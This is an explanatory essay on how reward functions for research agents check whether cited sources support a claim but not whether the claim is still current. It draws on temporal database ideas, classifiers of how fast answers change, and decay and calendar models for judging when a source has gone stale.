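# Outdated sources in the rewards of research agents: checking that a cited claim still holds

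## Why a claim backed by its source can still be false

A research agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that researches a question on the web over many steps. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, a 2025 survey by Li, Chen and colleagues of how developers train these systems, describes how an agent plans an investigation, searches, reads, changes course as it finds evidence, and ends with either a short answer or a cited report. The citations let readers check the work, but few do, as Seo, Jeong and colleagues note in *Verified Misguidance* (2026). Developers have therefore built automatic tests of whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it, and many now use the results in training.

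A source can support a claim word for word and the claim can still be false, because the facts changed after the source was written. A temporal check, which is a search for whether a supported claim still holds on the date of the report, is separate from a test of support.

### How a report earns a score

Developers often train an agent to imitate worked examples of research, then use reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure assigns the result a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make whatever led to high rewards more likely. Li and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs no expert demonstrations, only tasks and a reliable way of scoring them. For a question with one right answer, the scoring can be a plain comparison with no term for the date, R = g(ŷ, y), where ŷ is the agent's answer, y is a stored reference answer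 and g is a test such as an exact match.

Developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, to score a long report because there is no single right answer to compare it with. A model called the judge applies the rubric and returns the score. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test set for research reports on Chinese law, used 585 such criteria for 72 tasks, or about eight per task.

Judges also help compute the citation-support reward, the part of the total reward that is high when the cited text backs the claim. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how agents revise their reports, describes how to compute such a score. One model extracts the claims, software fetches the page cited for each one, and a judge labels each claim supported, contradicted or insufficient. The score is the share of cited claims labeled "supported".

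Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined the underlying test. A claim s passes if an ordinary hearer would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source. They deliberately avoid judging whether s is true and leave the source's quality to other measures. That was sensible for a test meant to be used alongside others. It is riskier in a reward, since training improves what the reward measures and may neglect the rest. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of a small research agent, acknowledges the same limit in its judge, which "measures support, not human judged correctness".

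### A headcount that passes the test

In an invented example, a trade magazine runs an article in March 2024 with the sentence "Corran Pumps employs 1,200 people." In May 2025 the company closes a factory and keeps 850 employees. On 5 December 2026 a user asks a research agent how big the company is. The agent writes "Corran Pumps employs 1,200 people" and links to the article.

The judge compares two identical sentences and returns "supported". The link works, the magazine is respectable, and the agent has quoted it correctly, but the number in the report is about 40% too high. If the agent had searched again, found the news of the closure and written 850, it would have done more searching for the same citation score. Training on this score alone therefore does not reward the agent for searching again.

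A judge that applied dates strictly would fail this claim, but it would also have to reject nearly every sentence in the present tense. Rashkin and colleagues attach a time t to every claim and interpret the claim relative to it. With t set to December 2026, the agent's sentence means that Corran employs 1,200 people in December 2026, and an article from March 2024 doesn't prove that. The same reasoning would reject even "Corran Pumps makes pumps", because hardly any page dates from the day of the report. The judge would also need to know the dates of both the page and the report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, the judge works from a summary of the page, which a cheaper model writes to save money, and a summary can easily omit the date.

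Some tests check more than whether a source supports a claim, but could still miss that the source is outdated. *LegalCiteTrust* scores each legal citation for existence (can one find the source?), fidelity (does the report describe it correctly?) and applicability (does it support this particular claim?), then multiplies the three scores. A repealed statute could score well on all three, since none of the definitions mentions whether the law is still in force. Seo and colleagues scored 761,495 citations from ten models for fidelity, suitability of source type, and fit between the source's purpose and the user's question. They found that 30.6% of citations distorted their source and 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source. The Corran citation could pass this test too, because none of the three scores measures a source's age.

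The judging instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, come closer. They require the judge to decide separately whether the original citation supports each claim and whether the claim is true given all the evidence. The judge may not use extra sources to make up for a bad citation. The Corran claim could be judged "supported" on the first question and "contradicted" on the second. The judge can reach that second verdict only if somebody has found the news of the closure and supplied it.

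### Four dates

"How old is this source?" has several answers, and agents and judges can easily take one for another. For the Corran article they might be:

| Date | In the example |
|---|---|
| Publication date: the day the page first appeared | 14 March 2024 |
| Last edit: the day somebody last changed the page | 2 September 2026, when the magazine replaced a photograph |
| Content time: the moment or period that the information describes | 31 December 2023, the day of the headcount in the company's accounts |
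| Date of the report | 5 December 2026 |

The article was last edited three months ago, but the number is almost three years old by its content time. Only the content time dates the headcount itself, and it is often the hardest of the four to find.

*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), an account of search for AI systems written partly at the Chinese search company Baidu, separates a page's publication date from its content time, the date of the information itself. Conventional search ranking measures freshness by publication date, which goes wrong in two cases the paper describes: a new article that repeats a policy the government has already replaced, and an old policy document that still describes the rule in force. The paper instead compares content time with an expiry boundary, the date before which information on a given question is probably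 out of date. The boundary depends on the question, so a page can be too old for one query and recent enough for another.

Content time is often a period, and a claim can be false because its figure covers a slightly different one. In the summer of 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026), a Turkish news report on the test, Google's Gemini answered 12,210 on 4 August. The fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from a running total of 14,526. The arithmetic was right, but the running total included 1 August, so the answer covered January to June plus one day of August.

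### The validity period

Database designers met this problem decades ago, because a personnel or bank record has to hold facts that stop being true. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines two terms for it. A fact's valid time is the time when it is true in the real world, and its transaction time is the time when the database holds it as current. These can differ, since a clerk may record in May an appointment that begins in June, or learn of a resignation a week late. Valid time can extend into the future, but transaction time cannot, because nothing can have been recorded at a future date.

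A claim's validity period, or valid time, is the span during which it is true. If that span runs from a up to b, the claim is current in a report dated r when a ≤ r < b. The claim that Corran has 1,200 employees stopped being true in May 2025, so it is not current in a report dated December 2026. But whether a page supports a claim depends only on the text of the page and the claim, not on the report's date. As long as neither text changes, the page still supports the claim, even after the claim has become false.

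The difficulty is with the end date, b, which the journalist who wrote about Corran in March 2024 could not have known. Databases have the same problem with any fact that is still true when somebody enters it, and a common solution is to store the word "now" as the end date. In *On the Semantics of “Now” in Databases*, Clifford, Dyreson and colleagues (1997) show the consequences with a lecturer called Jane, whose record has her employed from 1 June until "now". A query on 10 July about whether Jane is employed on 11 July returns no, but the same query on 12 July returns yes, even though nobody has changed the record.

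Storing "now" also assumes that somebody records every change by the time it takes effect, which Clifford and colleagues call the punctuality assumption. Offices often record changes late. If Jane's promotion takes effect on 8 July and the clerk enters it on the 11th, the database has the wrong job title for three days.

A present-tense sentence on a web page is like a record whose end date is "now", because it seems to still be true on whatever day you read it. A university employs someone to correct its records, but a magazine seldom updates a two-year-old article when a factory it mentions closes. The evidence that a claim has stopped being true is therefore usually on some other page, where reading the cited page more closely won't reveal it. Sometimes the cited page does contain the evidence, such as a law's fixed end date or a warning the page's owner has added at the top.

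### How supported claims expire

A superseded claim had proper support when it was published, but something has since overtaken it. This happens in four main ways, each with a different effect on the old claim.

The commonest is replacement by a newer value. In the Full Fact test, TRT Haber reports, several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly allowance for asylum seekers in the UK, although £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. DeepSeek still had Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, and Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters found similar slips in an earlier test of four AI assistants, EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, got answers with Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. (An outdated answer can come from a model's memory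 as well as from an old page, so these cases show how common the error is and not how often a citation stood behind it.)

A revision changes the value reported for the same period. For example, a statistics office might report in August that the economy grew 0.6% in the second quarter, then revise the figure to 0.4% in November, when it has fuller data. In database terms, the valid time (the period the figure describes) stays the same and only the record changes.

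A rule stops applying on a particular day when it is repealed or amended. In 2024 the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* reported that a chatbot gave £7,500 as the level above which British political parties must declare a donation. The figure had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. But £7,500 is still the right answer to a question about a donation from early 2023, because it was the law then.

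A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper, typically because the work was unsound. The claim that a law is in force was true until the law was repealed, but a retracted finding may never have been true, in which case its validity period is empty. A retraction removes the grounds for believing a finding but doesn't prove the opposite.

| What happened | Was the old claim true when published? | Is it still true with its period added ("In 2023 ...")? |
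|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Yes | Yes |
| Revision | It was the best estimate then | No, by the newer estimate |
| Repeal or amendment | Yes | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Possibly never | Nobody can rely on it |

### Dated and undated wording

The last column depends on how a sentence refers to time. "In 2023 the figure was X" states its content time, so if it is true, its validity period has no end. Readers take "The figure is X" to be about the time when they read it, so it becomes false when the figure changes. Similarly, Rashkin and colleagues do not count "George Harrison was 25 years old" as a complete proposition, because it does not specify when.

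Full Fact's *Andy Burnham repeats two incorrect claims during PMQs* (2026) reports how the number of hotels housing asylum seekers in the UK has changed. There were over 400 in the summer of 2023, 213 in July 2024 and about 140 in November 2026. Without their dates, these figures contradict one another, even though a page from the right month would support each of them.

A claim about a past event can also go out of date. Full Fact asked the chatbots when England last won a major football trophy. On some days several of them answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others 2022, which had been correct until the 2025 final. "Last" means "last before now", and "largest", "still" and "has never" also depend on when the claim is made.

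Stating the period a claim covers does not protect it against revision or retraction. "Growth in the second quarter was 0.6%" is wrong once the statistics office has revised the figure to 0.4%. A sentence that dates the estimate, such as "The office's first estimate, in August, was 0.6%," stays true. Likewise, "A 2019 paper reported that the drug works" stays true after the journal retracts the paper, but readers who have not heard of the retraction will be misled.

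An old figure doesn't answer a question about the present, even if it is dated. "At the end of 2023 Corran Pumps employed 1,200 people" is true and shows the reader how old the number is, but someone who needs to know how many people work there today still has to find the current figure, 850.

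## What present rewards for research agents check

A judge can check whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is still true on the date of the report. Four papers from 2026 publish the reward formulas used to train research agents, along with many of the instructions given to the judges. Two of the formulas score existence and support directly, a third counts support only when the agent's final answer is right, and the fourth does not score citations. None has a term for whether a claim is still true.

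### Existence and support

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a small open research agent with a two-part citation score. The first part, R_fmt, is the share of cited IDs that match passages the agent retrieved. Software can calculate this share because every retrieved passage has an ID, and the agent cites passages by ID.

For the second part, a judge gives each claim c two marks. Recall, r(c), is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Precision, p(c), is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim with no citation gets a recall of 0 if the judge thinks it needed one. The two marks combine into

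f(c) = 2 · r(c) · p(c) / (r(c) + p(c))

and the citation score is 0.6 times the average of f over all claims, plus 0.4 times R_fmt.

*DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts this score for its own agent and prints the judge's instructions. To mark recall, the judge receives the user's question, one statement from the report and the cited passages. It should answer "fully supported" when the statement and the passage are "almost identical". To mark precision, it only has to decide whether the passage contains some key point of the statement. The instructions don't mention the date of the source or of the report, or tell the judge to consider whether the statement still holds.

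In the Corran Pumps example, f = 1 for both the outdated headcount of 1,200, cited to the old magazine article, and the current 850, cited to news of the factory closure. Both teams train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several reports on the same question (eight, in both cases) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If seven reports give 1,200 and one gives 850, all eight get the same citation score, so it doesn't favour the right answer.

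A less careful report could sometimes score higher. Suppose the agent writes "Corran employed 1,200 people at the end of 2023", but the article gives no date for the headcount. The judge may well call this partly supported, so r = 0.5 and f falls to 0.67. The agent could bring f back to 1 by also citing the company's accounts, but leaving out the date would have the same effect with less work.

Support is also a small part of the total. The full reward in *DeepRubric* is

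R = 0.5 · R_rubric + 0.2 · R_format + 0.2 · R_cite + 0.1 · R_search

and the judge's marks for recall and precision make up 60% of R_cite, or 12% of the whole. Most of the other 40% of R_cite depends on whether the cited IDs are valid and the cited statements are more than a few characters long. There are small bonuses for citing at least six different passages and for spreading the citations evenly through the report.

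### Facts stored in the rubric

Half of that reward comes from the rubric, which can itself contain facts. To write a rubric, Zhu and colleagues have a model split a topic into increasingly narrow questions, retrieving documents for each, until it has a tree of about 55. The model picks about five of the narrowest questions and uses the evidence attached to them to write a research task and about seven criteria. About 58% of the criteria are factual, meaning that the report has to state something the stored documents support. The judge is given the evidence from those documents when it scores a factual criterion from 0 to 4, and R_rubric is the weighted average of the scores.

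The general-knowledge documents come from a copy of Wikipedia made in December 2018. A criterion based on this copy might require the report to give a company's headcount, or name a country's leader, as of 2018. This isn't a problem in training, because the agent searches the same copy and finds the same answer. If the agent searched the live web, a judge using the 2018 evidence would probably mark the current answer wrong.

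The same limit applies to an experiment on how well these criteria catch false statements. The team took 750 reports, replaced three to five facts in each with plausible wrong ones (such as a different name or year), and had a judge score both versions. Using these criteria, the judge scored the original higher about 94% of the time, compared with 87% using criteria written from an ordinary search on the question. That is good evidence that the criteria catch invented facts. But the judge detects mismatches with the stored evidence, which would include a figure that has since been updated.

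Shao and colleagues base their criteria on live search results, so the criteria start out more current. For most training questions, a model reads the top ten results and writes a set of criteria that apply throughout the run. During training, a model also compares the eight reports on each question, along with the searches behind them, and writes new criteria for whatever separates the better reports from the worse. The system keeps at most five of these added criteria per question, the ones on which the reports' scores differ most.

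Of the four designs, this one has the best chance of catching the Corran error. If one of the eight attempts found the closure, the model could add a criterion such as "states that Corran cut its workforce in 2025". If all eight say 1,200, they don't differ on that point, and the system deletes any added criterion on which every report scores the same. Shao and colleagues print their instructions for writing the added criteria and for judging reports against a criterion. Neither set mentions the age of a source or tells the model to check whether a claim still holds.

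Specific criteria seem to make better rewards, but they also go out of date. *DR Tulu* reports how many criteria state a definite fact ("mention benchmarks A and B") rather than only name a topic ("discuss benchmarks"). Definite facts made up 22% of the criteria that a model wrote from memory and 56% of those it wrote from search results. Agents trained on the search-based criteria did slightly better, averaging 56.7 on four benchmarks against 55.6. But "mention benchmarks A and B" is out of date once researchers move on to benchmark C, while a criterion that only names a topic can stay valid for years.

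The choice of training questions makes permanent criteria more likely to go out of date. The team's instructions for selecting questions favour those that need up-to-date information, and give a high mark to one asking for the current best result on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. The final training run took 70 days, so a permanent criterion containing that result could easily have gone out of date before the run ended.

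A stored answer has an even stronger effect in the reward designed by Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*. They train on puzzles that have one short answer at the end of a chain of facts. One puzzle leads from a charity through a hospital, a city and its bus depot to a scenic road, then asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. (It was the St. Lawrence Parks Commission.) Their method, citation-aware rubric rewards or CaRR, breaks the puzzle into single facts. A fact counts if the agent names everyone and everything involved, the cited pages fully support it, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. The total reward is

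R = (1 − α) · R_o + α · R_o · R̂_r

where R_o is 1 if the final answer matches the stored reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, R̂_r is the share of facts that count (divided by the highest share in the group), and α is 0.3.

Since R_o multiplies both terms, an agent whose answer differs from the stored one gets zero reward, however good its evidence. This holds even if the stored answer is out of date and the agent has found the new one. The judge cannot make an exception, because its instructions forbid it to argue for any other answer. None of the four prompts in the paper has an item on the date of a source or on whether a fact is still true. The answer to the puzzle about the road won't change, because the puzzle states its period, but the answer to a puzzle about who runs the road today could.

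### Paying for searches

The agent has to search again to learn that Corran has closed a factory. The rewards that cover searching are based on the number of calls, regardless of what the agent was looking for. Shao and colleagues reward up to three searches. Zhu and colleagues reward up to six calls to search or reading tools, each worth about 0.017 of the total reward.

The OPPO AI Agent Team (2026), in *O-Researcher*, penalises an agent for searching too much. The team, from the Chinese phone maker OPPO, uses the reward

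R = 0.6 · R_base + 0.2 · R_tool + 0.2 · R_format

where R_tool depends on N, the number of searches or the number of calls to open pages, whichever is smaller. R_tool is 0 if N is below 2, rises evenly from 0 to 1 as N goes from 2 to 8, and drops to −1 above 8. Suppose an agent has made eight searches and eight calls to open pages, and then does one more of each to see whether a headcount is current. R_tool falls from 1 to −1, which costs the agent 0.4 before the final rescaling. That is two thirds of the most it can earn for the quality of the report. Some limit on searching is sensible, since searches cost money and time, but this one treats a search that verifies a figure just like a redundant one.

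R_base, the quality score, is the average of a judge's marks for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. None of these four headings covers citations or the age of sources, though a criterion under one of them could. The format term checks only that the agent has used its markup correctly.

| Reward | Source exists | Source supports the claim | Claim is still true |
|---|---|---|---|
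| Shao and colleagues | Share of cited IDs that match retrieved passages | Judge marks every claim | No term |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same, with bonuses for number and spacing | Judge marks every claim | No term |
| Zhang and colleagues | Only text the agent retrieved counts as evidence | Judge marks each fact, but it pays only if the final answer is right | No term; the answer must match a stored one |
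| *O-Researcher* | No term | No term | No term |

Developers advise their agents to look for recent sources. Zhu and colleagues tell theirs to "prioritize recent work for fast-moving areas". Shao and colleagues gave the same advice to GPT-5, which produced most of the worked examples their agent imitated before reinforcement learning. Their agent can also filter its searches for scientific papers by publication year. But neither reward depends on whether the agent follows the advice or uses the filter.

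### Skills that the reward leaves out

Agents can get worse at skills their reward doesn't measure. The OPPO team tells its agent to cite a source for every key fact, but the reward has no term for whether the source supports the fact. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, 44% of the original model's citations were accurate. That fell to 29% after the model was trained to imitate worked examples, and recovered only to 32% after reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the score for report quality rose from 33 to 46 and then to 48. The missing reward term is only one possible cause of the fall in accuracy. Another is that the trained agent wrote longer, more complicated reports with many more citations.

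The *DR Tulu* run gives more direct evidence. The team switched off the citation score after 650 training steps, because it had levelled off and the calls to the judge were slowing everything down. Citation quality later dropped, so they switched it back on from step 3,350 until the end of the run at step 4,000. (A separate comparison, with and without the citation score, found similar performance.)

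The effect of adding a reward is clearer in CaRR. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the same agent on puzzles from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. The version rewarded only for the right answer cited 3.5 pages per puzzle on average and supported 5.3 of about 10 facts. The version with CaRR cited 4.3 pages and supported 6.6 facts. When both were allowed long searches, the CaRR version also got more answers right on the full benchmark, 24.8% against 18.9%.

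These experiments suggest that instructing an agent to do something is less effective than rewarding it for doing so. None of them measured whether an agent looks for newer information, but there is no obvious reason why that would be an exception.

### The case for testing support alone

The best defence of these rewards is that they are practical to run. A judge that tests whether sources support a report's claims needs only the report and the text the agent has already retrieved, so developers can rerun the test next month on the same material and expect much the same score. Checking whether a claim still holds requires a new search, which takes time and money and may return different results later.

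Live searches can make training slow and expensive. Shao and colleagues could not have shortened their 70-day run by adding computers, because the search services limited how fast the agent could call them. Zhu and colleagues avoided these limits and search fees by training entirely on stored documents, which also made results steadier from run to run. They put their total cost at about $1,700, against at least $30,000 for a version of DR Tulu that scored about the same on three benchmarks (68.3 for theirs, 68.2 for DR Tulu). Stored documents account for only part of the saving, because their agent also needed about a seventh as many practice reports. Still, a live lookup for every claim in each of the 72,000 reports it wrote would have removed much of the advantage.

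Judges also seem to be good at checking whether a source supports a claim. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 164 such decisions, and the judge was right 95% of the time, although all 164 came from ten attempts by one agent. Deciding whether a claim is still true is harder, because the evidence may be on a page that nobody has retrieved.

To learn to check whether a claim still holds, an agent needs practice with old and new pages that disagree. The stored documents used to train the agent in *DeepRubric* include a copy of one encyclopedia from one month, which offers little of that practice. The stored scientific papers may offer more, since later studies sometimes overturn earlier ones. The agent moved successfully from stored documents to live search, so a developer could argue that an agent can learn to do research on old documents and then find current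 facts on the live web. But Zhu and colleagues list rapidly changing information among the things their training data may not cover well.

All this is a good reason to keep testing whether sources support claims, since a recent source is no use if it doesn't back the claim. It is a weaker reason to test only support, because many claims don't need a new lookup, which limits the expense. For example, a search for who took over a Canadian road in 1970 doesn't need repeating. A developer who could estimate how quickly each kind of answer goes out of date could look up only the facts likely to have changed, such as headcounts, prices and office-holders.

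## Estimating how quickly an answer goes out of date

An agent can often judge from a question alone how quickly its answer is likely to change. For example, a share price goes out of date sooner than the height of a mountain. The agent can use this judgment to decide how old a page can be before its answer needs checking.

### Sorting questions by how often the answer changes

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduces FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that test what language models know about the current world. One class of questions has false premises, and the other three are sorted by how quickly their answers change. The answer to a never-changing question almost never changes (which breed of dog did Queen Elizabeth II keep?). The answer to a slow-changing question typically changes over several years (how many vehicle models does Tesla offer?), and the answer to a fast-changing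 one typically changes within a year or less (which game last won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game prize?).

The team left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and set a next review date for each of the rest. Questions can also move between classes. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but would become fast-changing if Musk married again.

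In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) proposed predicting how long a fact will stay true. They wanted to help a model tell which of its answers need an up-to-date source.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, reduced the problem to two classes, evergreen and mutable. Most of their 4,757 questions came from real users of an AI chat assistant, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest. Linguists labelled the users' questions, usually treating a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years. The team translated the questions so that the set covered seven languages, then trained a small text classifier, EG-E5, on about three quarters of them.

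On the remaining questions, EG-E5 had an F1 score of 0.906, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.637. F1 combines the share of a class that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, each given ten examples. A small classifier is therefore good enough for a first pass.

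EG-E5 misclassified evergreen questions as mutable twice as often as the reverse. For a research agent, this is the less serious error because it usually leads to an unnecessary search. The more serious errors were on questions like "How many works has Stephen King written?", which the classifier labeled evergreen. It also made errors on superlatives and on questions that depend on today's date or on whether somebody is still alive.

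An agent can't rely on its own uncertainty to tell whether an answer will go out of date, because a model can be sure of an outdated answer. Pletenev and colleagues measured how unsure 11 models were when answering 400 questions, half of which had answers that change over time. Uncertainty correlated only weakly with whether the answer changes (0.17 to 0.35). GPT-4o's decisions about when to search the web followed the labels for whether an answer changes more than twice as closely as they followed any measure of uncertainty.

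### Questions whose rate of change depends on the situation

An agent needs more than two classes of how quickly answers change to judge whether a page from last month is recent enough. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts the 4,031 questions in its RecencyQA dataset into twelve, from "within an hour" to "never". It also labels 2,910 of the questions as stationary, meaning that the answer always changes at about the same rate, and 1,121 as non-stationary, meaning that the rate depends on the situation. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary, because the answer can change within hours during the Games and not at all between them.

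Llama 3.3 classified each question 13 times, and the team used the most common class as the label. Three other models then voted on whether the question was stationary. Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, and their majority verdict matched the dataset's class 76% of the time and its stationarity label 78% of the time. Debatable labels are therefore part of the reason for a score well below 100% on this test.

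The team tested six open models, all small by the standards of late 2026. Gemma 3 27B did best, picking the exact class 52% of the time after seeing a few examples. It was within one class 79% of the time, so most of its errors were off by only one class.

Context-dependent questions were harder. The same model got 56% of stationary questions right and 42% of non-stationary ones. A short description of the situation raised the non-stationary score to 49% and hardly changed the stationary one. The team then gave Gemma the same question in two situations that called for different classes. It was right 47% of the time in the first and 45% in the second, but right in both only 15% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would have got both right about 21% of the time. Gemma seems to have often kept its answer when the situation changed.

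Part of the gap may come from how the team defined the groups. A question was labeled non-stationary if Llama's 13 attempts produced more than one class, even when the other three models had voted that it was stationary. Some of these questions may be hard to classify rather than non-stationary.

### A constant rate of change

To decide whether to search again, an agent has to turn a class into a probability. The simplest model assumes that an answer is equally likely to change on any day, however long it has already lasted. If it changes every τ years on average, a claim that is t years old still holds with probability

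P(t) = exp(−t/τ)

If an answer changes every two years on average, a six-month-old claim still holds with probability exp(−0.25), or about 78%, and a three-year-old claim with probability exp(−1.5), or about 22%.

The formula also gives a cutoff age. If the agent should use only claims that still hold with probability at least p, it should reject any claim older than τ · ln(1/p).

| Average time between changes | Still true after 6 months | Still true after 3 years | Age at which the probability falls to 90% |
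|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | Almost 0% | 3 days |
| 1 year | 61% | 5% | 38 days |
| 2 years | 78% | 22% | 77 days |
| 10 years | 95% | 74% | 13 months |

Suppose an answer changes every two years on average. For a report dated 5 December 2026, a source must date from 19 September 2026 or later to have at least a 90% chance of still being correct. An agent that accepted even odds could use sources from as far back as July 2025. The cutoff therefore depends on how much risk the developer will accept, as well as on how fast the answer changes.

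The age has to be measured from the content time. Suppose the Corran Pumps headcount changes every two years on average. If we measure from the end of 2023, the old figure has a 23% chance of still being right. If we measured from the magazine's last edit, the formula would wrongly give 88%.

Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, describe a system that stores answers from the web and reuses them while the estimated risk that they are out of date is at most 10%. To estimate how quickly answers go out of date, they fetched the pages behind about 8,000 questions, then fetched them again at intervals of up to a week. From the changes, they calculated a half-life for each class of question, the time after which a page has an even chance of having changed. It was 3 hours for fast-changing questions such as live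 scores, 15 hours for medium ones, 16 days for slow ones and 22 days for "timeless" ones.

Pages that state historical facts change every few weeks because of things like rotating banners and view counters, even though the facts stay the same. A small language model classified only 34% of 396 page changes as affecting the answer. Under the team's basic formula, which assumes that answers go out of date faster than single pages, the system would stop reusing even a timeless answer after about two days. A second version, which learns from more features of the question and the site, is less cautious. To estimate τ for a fact, a developer needs a history of the answer, such as a list of a company's past chief executives and the dates they served.

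Some search systems discount older pages at the same rate for very different questions. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) describes one that, by default, halves a page's recency score every 14 days whenever the user seems to want something recent. After eight weeks, the score has fallen to a sixteenth, whether the query is about a football result or the head of a central bank. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a search system for scientific papers that sorts queries into current, survey-like and foundational, and gives recency less weight for the last two.

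### Changes that follow a calendar

Many answers change on dates known in advance, and a formula that assumes a constant rate of change can be badly wrong about them. Suppose the rate is set to one change of US president every four years on average. A page from 19 January 2025 that names Joe Biden as president was out of date the next day, but the formula still gives it a 99.9% chance of being right on 21 January. A page from 21 January 2021 that names him was still right on 19 January 2025, when the formula gives it a 37% chance.

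Annual releases cause the same problem. The latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres doesn't change until the next award. With τ at one year, the formula gives a six-month-old answer a 61% chance of still being right, even when there has been no award since and the answer is certainly right. The day after a new award, it gives an answer from the day before the award a chance of almost 100%, although that answer is now wrong.

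When a law has a set start date, the newer page can be the wrong one to use. Suppose a parliament votes in June 2026 to raise a passport fee from £40 to £55 on 1 January 2027. In a report dated 5 December 2026, the correct fee is still £40, but an agent that prefers recent pages may give £55. The probability that £40 is correct drops from 1 to 0 on 1 January.

One remedy is to combine the constant rate with a calendar:

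P = exp(−t/τ) · (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · …

Here τ covers only unscheduled changes. Each scheduled event between the content time and the date of the report has its own q, the chance that the event changes the answer. For example, suppose a mayor has an even chance of losing each election, in a city where mayors leave unexpectedly once in 20 years on average. A three-year-old page naming the mayor has an 86% chance of being right if there has been no election since, and a 43% chance if there has been one. The passport fee is certain to change on 1 January, so q is 1 for that date, and no other date needs to be considered.

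Only some changes can be predicted from a calendar. Pletenev and colleagues list answers in older test sets that had become wrong by 2025, and group the changes into three kinds: expected, such as the host of the next Winter Olympics; occasional, such as an Italian footballer's move to another club; and less predictable, such as South Africa overtaking Nigeria as Africa's largest economy. For the last two kinds, a rough average rate of change may be the best estimate an agent can make without searching.

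### Expiry boundaries in Baidu's search system

Baidu's system predicts a cutoff date for each query directly, without estimating a rate first. This suits scheduled changes, since the natural boundary for "Who is the US president?" is the last inauguration. Zhong and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The system identifies queries for which outdated information is a problem.
2. For each one it collects highly ranked pages, with their publication dates and signals of how authoritative their sources are. A language model uses these to predict a cutoff date.
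3. If the prediction is uncertain, an AI agent examines it again, a step the paper calls reflection.
4. If the agent can't settle the matter, a person reviews the cutoff before it takes effect.
5. The system stores the approved cutoffs in a dictionary of queries. When a user's query matches an entry, it looks up the date, treats pages published earlier as possibly expired, and moves the newer ones up without changing their order among themselves.

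*RAG-Enhanced Large Language Models for Dynamic Content Expiration Prediction in Web Search* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Baidu paper, explains the prediction in more detail. For a query such as "Hong Kong Fire", a two-day-old report may have expired, while for "Traffic Regulations" a document several years old may still be valid. The model reads the passages around the dates on each page, proposes a cutoff, then works backwards to check whether the evidence fits it. If the sources point to different dates, the system chooses the date with the most support, giving more weight to relevant passages from authoritative sources. The instructions include examples of periodic events.

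Zhong and colleagues compared the new module with fixed freshness rules. The share of answers that passed an automatic evaluation rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the share of retrieved pages judged both useful and trustworthy rose by 3.4 points. In blind comparisons, people preferred the new system's answers more often than the old system's, by a margin of 2.4 points. These gains are modest, but they come from changing only one part of a large search system.

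The earlier paper's evidence is less direct. In a 14-day test on live traffic, the median age of the top four results fell by 6.9%, and by 12.8% for queries that especially needed fresh results. Any method that favours new pages would lower the median age, whether or not the old pages were wrong. When human evaluators compared the rankings for time-sensitive queries, they preferred the new ranking six times and the old one once. The reported percentages imply that they saw no difference in the rest of the roughly 200 comparisons.

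Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the module is an approximation, because it uses one cutoff for the whole query and compares that cutoff with each page's publication date, not its content time, which a separate module estimates. A cutoff also can't filter out the passport page from June 2026, which is recent enough but describes a fee that isn't yet in force.

This design would need changes to work for a research agent. The dictionary works for queries that many people type, but an agent's queries are often too long and specific to match an entry. Chen and colleagues also describe asking the large model for a cutoff during the search, or using a smaller model trained to imitate it. Either would cover new queries but take more computation. An agent also needs a separate cutoff for each claim, since it may take Corran's founding year, headcount and share price from the same article. If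 that article were three years old, it would still be a good source for the founding year, but a doubtful one for the headcount and a useless one for today's share price.

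## Finding out when a page was written and what period it describes

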